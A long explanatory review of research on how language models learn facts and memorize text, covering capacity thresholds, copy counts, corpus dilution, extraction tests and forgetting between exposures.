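The steepness of this curve is −F₂′(M) = αA/Mᵅ⁺¹. At the transition it equals rp/(1 − r). When r is small, 1 − r is close to 1, and rp is the fact's share *f* of all the data, so

*f* ≈ αA/Mᵅ⁺¹, or *f* ∝ 1/Mᵅ⁺¹.

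The *threshold frequency* is the lowest data share at which a model of a given size learns a fact. Capacity is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the same law applies to model size.

The quantization model gives the same exponent, because the rarest skill that fits in a model with N parameters has a frequency proportional to 1/Nᵅ⁺¹.

To test the law, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 equal groups whose frequencies followed a power law, and mixed them with web text at a ratio of 0.01. For each model size, they defined the threshold as the frequency of the most common group with recall below 80%. The threshold fell as model size increased, with an exponent of 1.152. The law predicts an exponent of 1.283, based on the α of 0.283 they had estimated from the loss on web text.

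With the measured exponent of 1.152, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare (10 to the power 1.152). The predicted exponent of 1.283 gives 19 times. Both gains are more than tenfold, so if the dataset grew in proportion to the model, the threshold, expressed as a share of the data, would fall faster than the share made up by a fixed number of copies. The agreement between the exponents supports the theory, but this experiment can't show that the threshold is a share instead of a count, because a fact's share and count rise together within each run.

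A test on real facts has the same limit. Gu and colleagues tested models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects with Wikipedia pages, and used monthly page views to estimate roughly how often the training data mentions each subject. For each model, they found the popularity above which it answered at least 60% of the questions correctly. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold generally fell as a power law in model size, though the slope differed between families.

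They also fitted one line to 30 models and used it to estimate the size of OpenAI's GPT-4. The trend is real but gives only a rough estimate, which was 514 billion parameters with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

### Learning more from fewer biographies

The theory implies that if a dataset's facts are all just below the threshold, discarding some and repeating the rest more often can raise the total number learned. Gu and colleagues tried this with a 410-million-parameter model, 1.28 million biographies and a mixing ratio of 0.2, training on 32 billion tokens each time.

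| Biographies kept | Exposures per biography | Recall | Equivalent number learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | about 200 | 23.5% | 300,000 |
| 640,000 | about 100 | 37.5% | 480,000 |
| 720,000 | about 90 | 39.8% | 510,000 |
| 800,000 | about 80 | 1.2% | under 20,000 |
| 1,280,000 | about 50 | 0.4% | none beyond guessing |

The recall figures appear to be percentages of all 1.28 million biographies, since recall never exceeded 25% for any attribute when the model trained on a quarter of them. If so, the model in the first row learned more than 90% of what it was trained on.

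Discarding biographies raises both the number of exposures to each remaining biography and its share of the training data, so the table alone doesn't show which matters. The longer run described earlier and the run with the quarter-sized set used the same model size and mixing ratio, and both gave each biography about 200 exposures. Recall was near zero in the longer run, which kept all 1.28 million biographies in the mixture, compared with 23.5% for the quarter-sized set. The two runs used different learning-rate schedules, but in a separate test with the smaller model, the choice of schedule made little difference.

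Gu and colleagues got similar results with real biographies. They took the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 Wikipedia biographies, added ten paraphrases of each, and continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture that was one-tenth biographies. Discarding half the biographies quadrupled the number of birth dates the model learned. Rewriting facts in a very short form worked even better, because more repetitions fit into the same number of tokens. When the short versions were 30% as long as the original dataset, the model learned about 20 times as many.

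Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, support the finding with a different method. They used the training loss to choose which texts to keep, to limit the number of facts and make their frequencies more equal. A 110-million-parameter model trained on the reduced Wikipedia data memorized 1.3 times as many facts as one trained in the standard way, and matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full dataset.

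### Facts and rules

The argument depends on facts that take a lot of capacity to store. A random birth date takes about 15 bits, and knowing it doesn't help the model predict anyone else's. A rule may take few bits, and each of them can lower the loss on every example that follows the rule, so what matters is the combined share of the training data that those examples make up.

Gu and colleagues added worked examples of finding the largest of 30 numbers to a mathematics dataset, making up less than 0.02% of its tokens. A 70-million-parameter model that took half its training data from this dataset solved 60% of new problems after seeing fewer than 3,500 distinct examples, whereas models of the same size had learned nothing from biographies that made up a fifth of their training data. Learning the rule for finding the largest number still had a threshold, and performance rose suddenly with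 both model size and mixing ratio.

Real facts are somewhere in between. Many are partly predictable from other text, as when a surname suggests a nationality, but the theorem assumes no such overlap. Real facts also differ in frequency and difficulty, so each has its own threshold. A model's knowledge of a large mixed dataset such as Wikipedia should therefore rise gradually, even if each fact follows the theory exactly.

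### Do large models run short of capacity?

The theory assumes that a model has trained long enough for its capacity to limit what it learns. In their long runs, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model on about 7,300 tokens per parameter and the larger on 310. The first ratio is extreme, but the second is well below that of Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly 1,900. Long training seems to use up spare capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a 6-million-parameter model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter couldn't reach a low loss on its original data and on new data at the same time.

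The evidence is much weaker for larger models. Gu and colleagues also saw a transition in mixing ratio at 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but they trained these models on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, less than one per parameter. The 6.9-billion-parameter model had to learn 10,000 biographies, or about half a million bits, and could store perhaps 14 billion bits. It was far from fully trained, so it may just have needed more exposures.

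Even if the law holds for large models, their thresholds would be very low. In the experiment on discarding biographies, the 410-million-parameter model learned most of them when each appeared once in about 360 million tokens, but almost none when each appeared once in 400 million. If the measured exponent held for a model 100 times as large, the threshold frequency would be about 200 times lower, or roughly once in 75 billion tokens. A fact at that threshold would appear about 200 times in a training run of 15 trillion tokens. This is a long extrapolation from small models, but it suggests that a large model could fail to learn facts that occur dozens of times.

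The closest independent test is *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first trained small networks on a mixture of 32 artificial tasks. The networks learned the features with the highest product of frequency and contribution to the loss, much as the capacity argument predicts. Training up to ten times longer didn't help them learn the rest. The researchers then inserted two new tasks, comparison and modular addition, into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. When the tasks were rare, only the larger models learned them.

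The language-model runs that Huang and colleagues compared differed only in the task's frequency, so the number of exposures again rose with the task's share of the training data. They suggest a somewhat different explanation from Gu and colleagues: a small model begins to learn the rare task each time it sees an example, but common text keeps producing large updates that overwrite what it has just learned. On their account, a larger model predicts the common text well enough that those updates become weak. Gu and colleagues' theory describes only the best final state of a model, so both explanations could be right.

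Other recent studies are consistent with a limit set by model size, though none repeats the runs with 3,000 exposures. In *Neurograf v1* (2026), which covers a family of Romanian language models trained on the same data, accuracy on a factual quiz was 51.6% at 1.5 billion parameters and 65.0% at 6 billion. The differences between sizes were larger than the later gains from training any one model longer. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* reports that OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare entities correctly, while the 13-billion-parameter model learned to after about a trillion tokens. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) relates factual recall to model size and topic frequency, but notes that only controlled pre-training could show that frequency is the cause.

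Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give a reason to doubt that missing knowledge explains the largest models' errors. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished storing a fact from recalling it. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. The share of facts that weren't stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter version. In GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, it was 2% to 5%.

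Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts about popular subjects and 94.5% of those about obscure ones. The gap in recall was much larger. Without reasoning first, the model could answer questions about 84.6% of the stored facts on popular subjects but only 63.3% of those on obscure ones. A test like PopQA would count a fact as missing whether the model hadn't stored it or couldn't recall it, so for the largest models its popularity threshold may partly measure how easily they recall a fact. However, most facts on Wikipedia are fairly prominent, and much rarer facts could still be below the threshold even for these models.

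## How many copies does it take to memorize a text, and why do larger models need fewer?

A model rarely reproduces a passage word for word after training on a single copy. The number of copies it needs depends on its size and on how memorization is tested.

### Testing for memorized text

Tests of verbatim memorization prompt a model with the beginning of a training passage, called the *prefix*. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a string *extractable* with *k* tokens of context if it follows some *k*-token prefix in the training data and the model produces it from that prefix under *greedy decoding*. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with that number, the number is extractable. In the paper's experiments,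 the model had to match 50 tokens exactly, or about 25 words.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, can miss text that a user would soon obtain by asking repeatedly. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) tested a passage on a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Greedy decoding matched the original for 36 tokens, then diverged because the next correct token was only the second most likely. When each token was drawn at random according to the model's probabilities, the model reproduced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

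They therefore count a passage as extractable if it appears at least once in *n* samples with at least some chosen probability. If one sample reproduces the passage with probability *q*, the probability that at least one of *n* samples does is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* at 16.2%, 14 samples give a chance above 90% of reproducing the text at least once. *q* can be calculated without drawing any samples, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, a sample reproduces all of them about once in 200 tries, compared with about three times in five at 99% per token. Greedy decoding would reproduce the text in both cases, so it can also overstate what a user sees in a few tries.

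The measured rate of memorization depends heavily on the test. On 10,000 emails from the training data, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from a model with 2.8 billion parameters and 3.07% from the one with 12 billion. With unlimited samples, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. The gap between the two tests was also wider for phone numbers with more copies in the training data.

A model can complete very predictable text, such as a list of consecutive numbers, without having memorized it. To estimate how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prefixes to GPT-2, an older OpenAI model trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes another check, in which researchers took 1,000 sequences that a 1-billion-parameter model had memorized, removed every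 exact copy from the data and trained a new model. The new model could still complete more than 60% of the sequences. Many such sequences are licences and other boilerplate, so near-copies probably remained in the data. Counting only exact copies can therefore understate a model's exposure to a text.

Requiring an exact match can also be too strict a test of memorization. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) includes a book passage whose reference copy contained a typo. The model had no measurable chance of reproducing that copy exactly, but an 86% chance of producing a version within five edits of it.

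### Early evidence

In 2020, researchers tested GPT-2 on web addresses that appeared from a few to several hundred times in a single training document. They prompted each version of the model with the opening shared by all the addresses and sampled 10,000 continuations. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced every address that occurred at least 33 times. A version with 345 million parameters produced only some of them, and one with 117 million produced none. Even with an easier prompt and a more thorough search, the smallest version recovered only the address that occurred 359 times. Since all the copies were in one document, the threshold may differ for copies scattered across a corpus.

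When Carlini and colleagues looked at a whole corpus, they found that memorization increased gradually with the number of copies, without a sharp threshold. They studied GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text. They drew about 500,000 passages from the Pile, with equal numbers at each level of duplication. The fraction of passages that could be extracted from the models rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 added about as much as going from 100 to 1,000 would.

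The share of passages completed also rose with model size, by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase, and with the length of the prefix. The largest model completed 33% of the passages from a 50-token prefix and 65% from a 450-token prefix. These percentages are high because the sample contains so much repeated text. In a random sample of the Pile, the largest model completed 7% of 1,000-token passages and the smallest completed 4%.

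Carlini and colleagues also tested other model families. Larger models again memorized more, but the effect of copies was less regular. T5 models, which are trained to fill in missing words, memorized far less than GPT-Neo models. The 3-billion-parameter T5 memorized 3.5% of the sequences with 100 copies, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size. T5 models memorized sequences with 138 to 158 copies more often than sequences with 159 to 196, because the first group consisted largely of blank space, which is easy to predict.

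Another replication used models trained on data with duplicates removed. For sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, this reduced the memorized fraction from 3.6% to 1.2%. For sequences with more than about 100 copies it didn't help, probably because the filter had missed near-copies. In the OPT family, whose training data overlaps with the Pile but isn't identical, even a 66-billion-parameter model memorized less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. Size therefore predicts memorization well within a family, but not always across families.

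In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) compared model sizes more cleanly by using Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. Sequences with fewer than six duplicates and no obvious pattern made up 4.49% of what the 70-million-parameter model had memorized and 11.34% of what the 12-billion-parameter model had. Larger models memorized more of every kind of text, but the increase was steepest for these rarer sequences.

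*Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) measured how many passes over a dataset a model needs to memorize a given fraction of it. The models had 125 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. The paper counts a token as memorized if the model ranks it first given the original text before it. This test is much easier to pass than extraction, because it checks one token at a time and a model can pass by guessing a predictable word. Models of every size reached 40% within the first few passes, but larger models needed fewer passes to reach 90%.

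### Sixty-four, thirty-two and sixteen copies

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) give the most direct estimate of how many copies each model size needs. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch, in a single pass over the same 83 billion tokens. About 2% of the data was 8,192-token excerpts from old books, and the rest was educational web text. They divided the excerpts into groups of 500 and included the excerpts in each group a different number of times, from 1 to 128.

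They then gave the models the start of an excerpt and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original. Their main score is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the original. Unrelated passages score about 0.18. The table also gives the *perplexity* of the original continuation, which is the exponential of the average loss per token and equals 1 when the model assigns every token a probability of 1.

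| Copies | Overlap, 1 billion parameters | Overlap, 8 billion | Perplexity, 1 billion | Perplexity, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 26.0 | 16.1 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| 128 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

They judged that substantial recall began at about 64 copies for the smallest model, 32 for the middle one and 16 for the largest. With 32 copies, the largest model reproduced 8,000 tokens without an error for 46 of the 500 excerpts, starting from 50 tokens.

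The figures 64, 32 and 16 are approximate, because Xu and colleagues read them off a chart of average scores that has no marked threshold for "substantial" recall. They also used only greedy decoding, and the results of Hayes and colleagues suggest that this would miss some of what the models had memorized. At eight copies, both models' overlap scores were still about what unrelated text would give, though their perplexity had already fallen sharply.

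The numbers also depend on where in a text the test begins. Recall was best when the prefix came from the start of the excerpt and dropped sharply when it came from slightly later. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each copy with unrelated text. Even with 128 copies, neither the 1-billion nor the 8-billion-parameter model could recite the repeated part, although both predicted it much better than text that appeared only once.

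Xu and colleagues extrapolate that a 70-billion-parameter model might memorize a text after two or three exposures. A straight line through their three points on logarithmic axes gives about four. But three points are weak evidence for a trend, and a 70-billion-parameter model is almost nine times as large as the largest they trained. The 8-billion-parameter run also had a lower learning rate, a shorter warm-up and stronger weight decay (which pulls the parameters towards zero), so size wasn't the only difference between the runs. A 70-billion-parameter model would also normally train on far more than 83 billion tokens.

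*Apertus* (2025), a report on Swiss open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, comes closest to a test at that size. The researchers also inserted book excerpts into the training data and found little verbatim recall of ordinary prose with up to 128 exposures. Recall was higher for repetitive, structured passages, often because the models had learned a template rather than the particular text. But the researchers trained both models with a method that leaves some tokens out of the loss to prevent memorization, so the extrapolation remains untested. In Xu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, the same method kept the overlap score below 0.4 at 128 copies, compared with more than 0.95 without it.

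### Other kinds of data and other tests

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) found much weaker effects for naturally repeated sentences. The study looked up the exact number of copies of sentences from six novels in two public training corpora. It then tested whether a 1-billion-parameter model had a lower loss on a real sentence than on one absent from the training data, usually a real sentence with one word changed. The test picked out the real sentences only slightly better than chance, and no better with hundreds of copies than with a few. It worked well only for famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies.

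This doesn't contradict the threshold of 16 to 64 copies, because the sentences were only 10 to 16 words long, whereas Xu and colleagues repeated passages of several thousand words and prompted the models with the beginning. Sentences also vary in how predictable they are, which makes it hard to tell whether a small drop in loss on a short sentence comes from repetition. Nik Khah reduced that problem by comparing the loss on the same sentence in models trained on the two corpora. The model whose corpus had more copies tended to have a slightly lower loss, but the rank correlation was only −0.08 for models with about 7 billion parameters and −0.07 for those with about 13 billion.

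Exposure thresholds also exist for models that predict measurements instead of words. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, continued training six such models on rainfall records in which they had planted copies of selected series. A planted series counted as detectable if the model's predictions of it improved clearly more than its predictions of series it hadn't trained on. This test measures lower loss, so it is easier to pass than a test of verbatim reproduction.

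After 20 exposures, 40% of the exactly copied series stood out in a Chronos model with 46 million parameters, and 80% in one with 709 million. Differences between model families were larger. A TimesFM model with 200 million parameters reached the threshold after 9 or 10 exposures, Lag-Llama reached it after 80, and Moirai showed no sign of memorization after 320. The learning rates also differed, so the models' designs may not be the only cause.

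Yang and colleagues warn that their set-up makes memorization easier than it would be in pre-training. The planted series made up 19% of a small corpus, whereas a single series might make up one ten-millionth of a real pre-training corpus. The models went over the corpus ten times, and the planted series were part of the last data they trained on, so no later training could overwrite them. The researchers expect memorization in pre-training to take more exposures, but they haven't measured how many more. The same caution applies to any experiment that inserts copies into a short final stage of a language model's training.

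### Why size matters

*FictionalQA* (2025) notes in its literature review that studies consistently find larger models memorize text after fewer repetitions. The reason is less clear. A larger model may gain more from each exposure, have more room to store text, or forget less when it trains on other data. It also predicts ordinary prose better to begin with, so it has less to learn about any particular passage.

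The perplexities that Xu and colleagues report help separate that head start from the effect of additional copies. With one copy, the 8-billion-parameter model's loss per token was 0.48 lower than the 1-billion-parameter model's. With eight copies, it was 1.31 lower. Going from one copy to eight reduced the larger model's loss by 1.55 and the smaller one's by 0.72, so the same additional copies helped the larger model about twice as much. Since reciting a passage requires a high probability for nearly every token, a model that gains more per copy needs fewer copies to recite it.

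A higher learning rate doesn't explain this, because the larger model had the lower one. Tirumala and colleagues likewise found that larger models needed fewer passes when every model had the same learning rate. They also found that larger models had generally memorized more before their predictions on new text began to get worse, so overfitting isn't the whole explanation either.

But these losses were measured at the end of training, so they reflect both what the model learned from the copies and what it forgot in between. Tirumala and colleagues tested forgetting separately by inserting a batch of new text once and then resuming normal training. The fraction of the batch's tokens that the model predicted correctly fell quickly at first, then levelled off at a higher value in larger models. They conclude that larger models forget less. However, a larger model would also have predicted more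 of those tokens correctly without training on them, so part of the difference may be the same head start. The results would also fit Huang and colleagues' proposal, made for rare tasks, that common text overwrites less in a large model.

The evidence for capacity is the weakest. Tirumala and colleagues added vocabulary entries that never occurred in the text to a 125-million-parameter model, which gave its last layer more parameters, and the model memorized faster. But it is hard to see how parameters for unused tokens would store the passages. Capacity also seems to have been sufficient in Xu and colleagues' experiment. At the 1-billion-parameter model's perplexity of 26, a token carries about 4.7 bits, so the 500 excerpts with 32 copies contain about 19 million bits. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimates, a model of that size can hold 1 to 2 billion bits. Capacity could still matter if the model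 gains more by using it for patterns in the web text, as in Gu and colleagues' theory.

### What a threshold in copies means

Nearly all these studies compare texts within a fixed corpus, where a text's count and its share of the corpus rise together. This is true of the GPT-2 addresses, the planted rainfall series, the work of Carlini and colleagues within each model family, and the work of Xu and colleagues. The thresholds of 64, 32 and 16 copies that Xu and colleagues found could equally be thresholds of 0.0006%, 0.0003% and 0.00016% of the training tokens. This doesn't affect their comparison of model sizes, because a given number of copies was the same share of the training data for all three models.

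Nik Khah used two corpora of different sizes, but the comparison can't separate the number of copies from their share of the training data either. It ranks sentences by the ratio of their copy counts in the two corpora. Dividing each count by the size of its corpus changes all these ratios by the same factor, so the ranking and the correlation stay the same.

Tirumala and colleagues did hold each text's share constant, because every additional pass repeated the whole dataset. Memorization still increased, so a text's share alone doesn't determine whether a model has memorized it. But their result doesn't show what would happen if the number of copies stayed the same and the corpus grew.

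Batch size mattered too, even when the number of copies and their share of the data were fixed. When Xu and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model on the same data in batches of 0.5 million to 2 million tokens, the overlap score for frequently repeated excerpts was up to 0.15 higher with the largest batches. Those runs took only a quarter as many gradient steps as the runs with the smallest batches and were worse at predicting ordinary text.

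An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would still begin to recite a book excerpt at about 16 copies if the threshold depends on the number of copies, but it would need about 2,900 if the threshold depends on their share of the training data. The dilution experiment by Wei and colleagues tests which is closer to the truth.

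## Are the same copies memorized less in a larger corpus?

The same number of copies has a weaker effect in a larger corpus. Wei and colleagues inserted identical sets of texts into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. On nearly every test, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies in the larger corpus. They conclude that memorization depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. But their results fit neither a rule based on the number of copies alone nor one based on share of the corpus alone.

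### How the experiment works

Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on each corpus, with and without the inserted texts. They call the models trained without insertions "standard". The smaller corpus is the first 100 billion tokens of the larger one, so both contain the same kind of web text.

The inserted texts represent material that a model should not memorize. Some are 1,000-character passages from books and Wikipedia, which stand in for copyrighted text. Others are texts with personal details, such as invented biographies, the openings of European court cases, and chats. The rest are benchmark questions with their answers, which would inflate a model's test scores if it memorized them.

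The researchers randomly assigned each text to receive 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with the zero-copy texts serving as controls. Random assignment ensures that the texts with many copies aren't simply easier to learn, as boilerplate may be in an ordinary corpus. The researchers also deleted 7,540 documents that overlapped with the inserted texts, so that the counts would be accurate.

The copies average about 98 tokens, and each is placed between two ordinary documents. Texts with 256 copies are the rarest group, but they supply about half of all insertions.

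To check whether interference between the inserted texts had distorted the results, the researchers trained three more 1-billion-parameter models, each with only one kind of inserted text (copyright, privacy or benchmark). Each model memorized its texts about as well as the model with all three kinds did. So how well a model memorizes a text doesn't seem to depend on the total share of inserted text in the training data, at least when that share is this low.

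### Results at each number of copies

The paper plots the comparison between the two corpora without listing the values, but it lists scores for both models trained on the larger corpus in a test of *membership inference*, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a given text. The score in the simplest version of the test is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen control of the same kind. Guessing gives 50%. MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

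| Copies in 500 billion tokens | Book passages, 1 billion parameters | Book passages, 8 billion | Biographies, 1 billion | Biographies, 8 billion | MMLU questions, 1 billion | MMLU questions, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 54% | 51% | 54% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 56% | 56% | 65% | 52% | 63% |
| 16 | 55% | 73% | 70% | 90% | 58% | 86% |
| 64 | 73% | 99.6% | 93% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
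| 256 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The standard 8-billion-parameter model, which never trained on any of these texts, scores between 46% and 55% on the same test. A single copy in 500 billion tokens therefore had no reliably detectable effect. The book passages probably score lower than the biographies because some passages are much easier to predict than others, whereas the biographies all follow one template.

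By this test, even the larger corpus gives almost no protection at 256 copies, or at 64 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Dilution can make the most difference where the scores climb steeply, at about 4 to 16 copies for the larger model and 16 to 64 for the smaller one. Other tests also show strong memorization at high counts. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus was right 86% of the time when asked to pick a person's email address from 15 similar ones for highly duplicated biographies.

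In the smaller corpus, Wei and colleagues found clear effects at low counts. With 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model supplied missing details with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt included enough of the rest. A single copy of a question raised accuracy on three benchmarks: PopQA, HellaSwag (common sense) and PIQA (everyday physics). Chats were harder to exploit. The same model had to match a description of a person to one of ten usernames, and its best accuracy was 34%, for chats with 64 copies.

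Benchmark scores can exaggerate the effect of dilution, because a model that trains for longer also gets better at questions it has never seen. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 28% on MMLU after 100 billion tokens and 54% after 500 billion. If copies of the answers raise both models to 100%, the first gains 72 points and the second only 46, so the second curve is flatter even if the copies work equally well. Random details such as the identification codes in the biographies avoid this problem, because training on more web text doesn't help a model guess them.

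In the table, the 8-billion-parameter model with 16 copies scored about as well on book passages and biographies as the 1-billion-parameter model did with 64, and it scored better on MMLU. So a model about seven times as large (8.3 billion parameters against 1.2 billion) needed roughly a quarter as many copies. If a developer also enlarged the corpus sevenfold, the increase in model size could offset much or all of the dilution.

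### What counts as a copy

The number of exposures depends on which texts one treats as the same. For two further models, Wei and colleagues replaced each copy of the repeated biographies and MMLU questions with a different paraphrase. When the prompt gave all the other details of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the missing one correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% with exact copies. When the prompt gave only the name, paraphrases worked better than exact copies at high counts. On the original MMLU questions, the models trained on paraphrases did no better than chance.

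One small benchmark uses sentences with omitted words, and many of its questions share their first sentence. The random assignment put some of these questions in the group with no copies and others in groups with many. Models trained with the insertions got more than half of the "zero-copy" questions right, while the standard models got almost none right. The researchers therefore consider this benchmark unsuitable for studying dilution.

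### When the copies come

To test whether the timing of the copies matters, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. They inserted the usual texts only in the first or second half of training, or only in one of its four quarters. Every model was trained on the same copies, which made up the same 0.08% of its training data.

The model trained on the copies only in the first quarter of training hadn't memorized them by the end. The model trained on them only in the last quarter memorized more than one trained on them throughout.

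The researchers also tested the models every 2,000 steps on texts with 256 copies. They measured the loss on Wikipedia passages and whether the model preferred the sentence it had trained on to a paraphrase. Memorization rose while the models were training on the copies, peaked after the last copy, and then faded. The first-quarter model still had 36,000 steps left after its last copy, or about 75 billion tokens of other text.

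The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, doesn't explain why late copies last better. It fell smoothly over the run to a tenth of its peak, and was already at about a quarter of the peak when the last quarter of training began. Late copies therefore changed the parameters less than early ones, but the text that followed also overwrote them less.

Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training. However, their tests give only a lower bound on what a model remembers, so a model may still retain something the tests don't detect.

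### Count, share or something in between

Suppose memorization depends on *n*/*D*ᵇ, where *n* is the number of copies and *D* is the size of the corpus. If *b* is 0, only the count matters. If *b* is 1, only the share matters, and a corpus five times as large takes five times as many copies to produce the same effect. If *b* is ½, that larger corpus takes about 2.2 times as many.

The scores from the larger corpus can be used to work out what each rule predicts for the smaller one. With *b* = 1, for example, 4 copies in 100 billion tokens are equivalent to 20 in 500 billion, and interpolating between the scores for 16 and 64 copies gives 91%. These are the predictions for biographies and the 8-billion-parameter model:

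| Copies in 100 billion tokens | *b* = 0 (count) | *b* = ½ | *b* = 1 (share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 60% | 69% |
| 4 | 65% | 79% | 91% |
| 16 | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rules differ most at 4 copies and not at all at 64. Wei and colleagues found stronger memorization in the smaller corpus at the same count, so *b* must be greater than 0, but they didn't estimate its value. Their example of a password that a model memorizes better from a smaller corpus would hold for any positive *b*. In their 2026 conference talk, they attributed the gap between the curves to dilution but didn't compare it with the gap that a share rule would predict.

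How well their advice to dilute sensitive data works depends on *b*. Expanding the corpus from 100 billion tokens to the 15 trillion of a model like Llama 3.1 dilutes a text 150-fold. Matching the effect of 16 copies in the smaller corpus would then take 2,400 copies if *b* is 1, but only about 200 if *b* is ½. Even ½ may be too high for some of what a model learns, since Souly and colleagues found that the effect of poisoned documents depended on their number and hardly on their share.

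There is also evidence that share alone doesn't determine memorization. In the timing runs, the copies arrived at a steady rate within each period, so their share stayed constant, but memorization kept rising until the last copy arrived. It also rose with repeated passes in the experiments by Tirumala and colleagues. Adding copies therefore strengthens memorization even when their share stays the same, although adding other text without more copies weakens it.

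The results also don't show the sharp threshold that Gu and colleagues found for facts. That threshold would be about once in 1.3 billion tokens for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, extrapolating from their 410-million-parameter model. In the larger Hubble corpus, a text with 64 copies appears only once in 7.8 billion tokens, but the 1-billion-parameter model's loss still set such texts apart with scores of 73% to 93%. A lower loss is easier to detect than recall of a fact, and the model may not yet have forgotten the most recent copies. Still, the scores rise gradually with the number of copies instead of jumping from chance to certainty.

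### What else changes with the corpus

The model trained on the larger corpus took about five times as many gradient steps. By the end it was also better at predicting text in general, which may have changed how much it learned from each copy. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of a lower share.

In both runs, the learning rate warmed up over about 2,400 steps to the same peak and then fell to the same final value, though the fall took more steps in the longer run. Since the copies were spread throughout each run, the model trained on them at about the same mix of high and low learning rates in both. But the longer run made about five times as many updates on other text at those rates, so there was more opportunity for the model to lose what it had learned from the copies.

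The effect of longer gaps between copies is harder to separate from that of a lower share, because the average gap between *n* copies in *D* tokens is *D*/*n*, the inverse of the text's frequency.

The timing runs suggest that forgetting could account for much of the dilution effect. They changed only when the copies arrived, keeping the count, the share, the model size and the length of the run constant, and the results ranged from strong memorization to none. Dilution also gives the model more time to forget after the last copy. When 16 copies of a text are placed at random, an average of about 6 billion tokens follow the last one in the smaller corpus and about 29 billion in the larger.

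## How does knowledge build up and fade between exposures?

A model's final knowledge depends on how much it learns from each exposure and how much of that it forgets before the next one. When information makes up a smaller share of the training data, the gaps between exposures are longer and the model forgets more in between, so the share can matter even if learning happens one exposure at a time.

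### Invented facts in a real training run

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured how knowledge builds up and fades in the open OLMo models. OLMo's developers publish saved states from partway through training and the exact order of the data, so the researchers could resume a run and change only a few sequences. They did this with models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters that had trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens.

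Researchers had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They inserted 40 of the passages into the training data once each. They inserted another 40 word for word ten times, 100 steps apart, and the last 40 on the same schedule but in different words each time. Each batch held about 4 million tokens. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on ordinary data alone for another 1,500 steps.

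For each passage, the researchers wrote 15 incomplete sentences and tracked the log probability that the model gave to the missing words. Five sentences came straight from the passage, five were rewordings, and five required the model to combine several statements. The *gain* from an exposure is the rise in log probability from just before it to the highest point in the next 50 steps. The peak comes slightly late because the optimizer carries part of each update over into later steps. *Retention* is the fraction of the total gain that remains *t* steps after the peak that follows the last exposure:

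retention(*t*) = (log probability at *t* − log probability before the first exposure) / (log probability at the peak − log probability before the first exposure).

It is 1 if the model has kept everything and 0 if it is back where it started.

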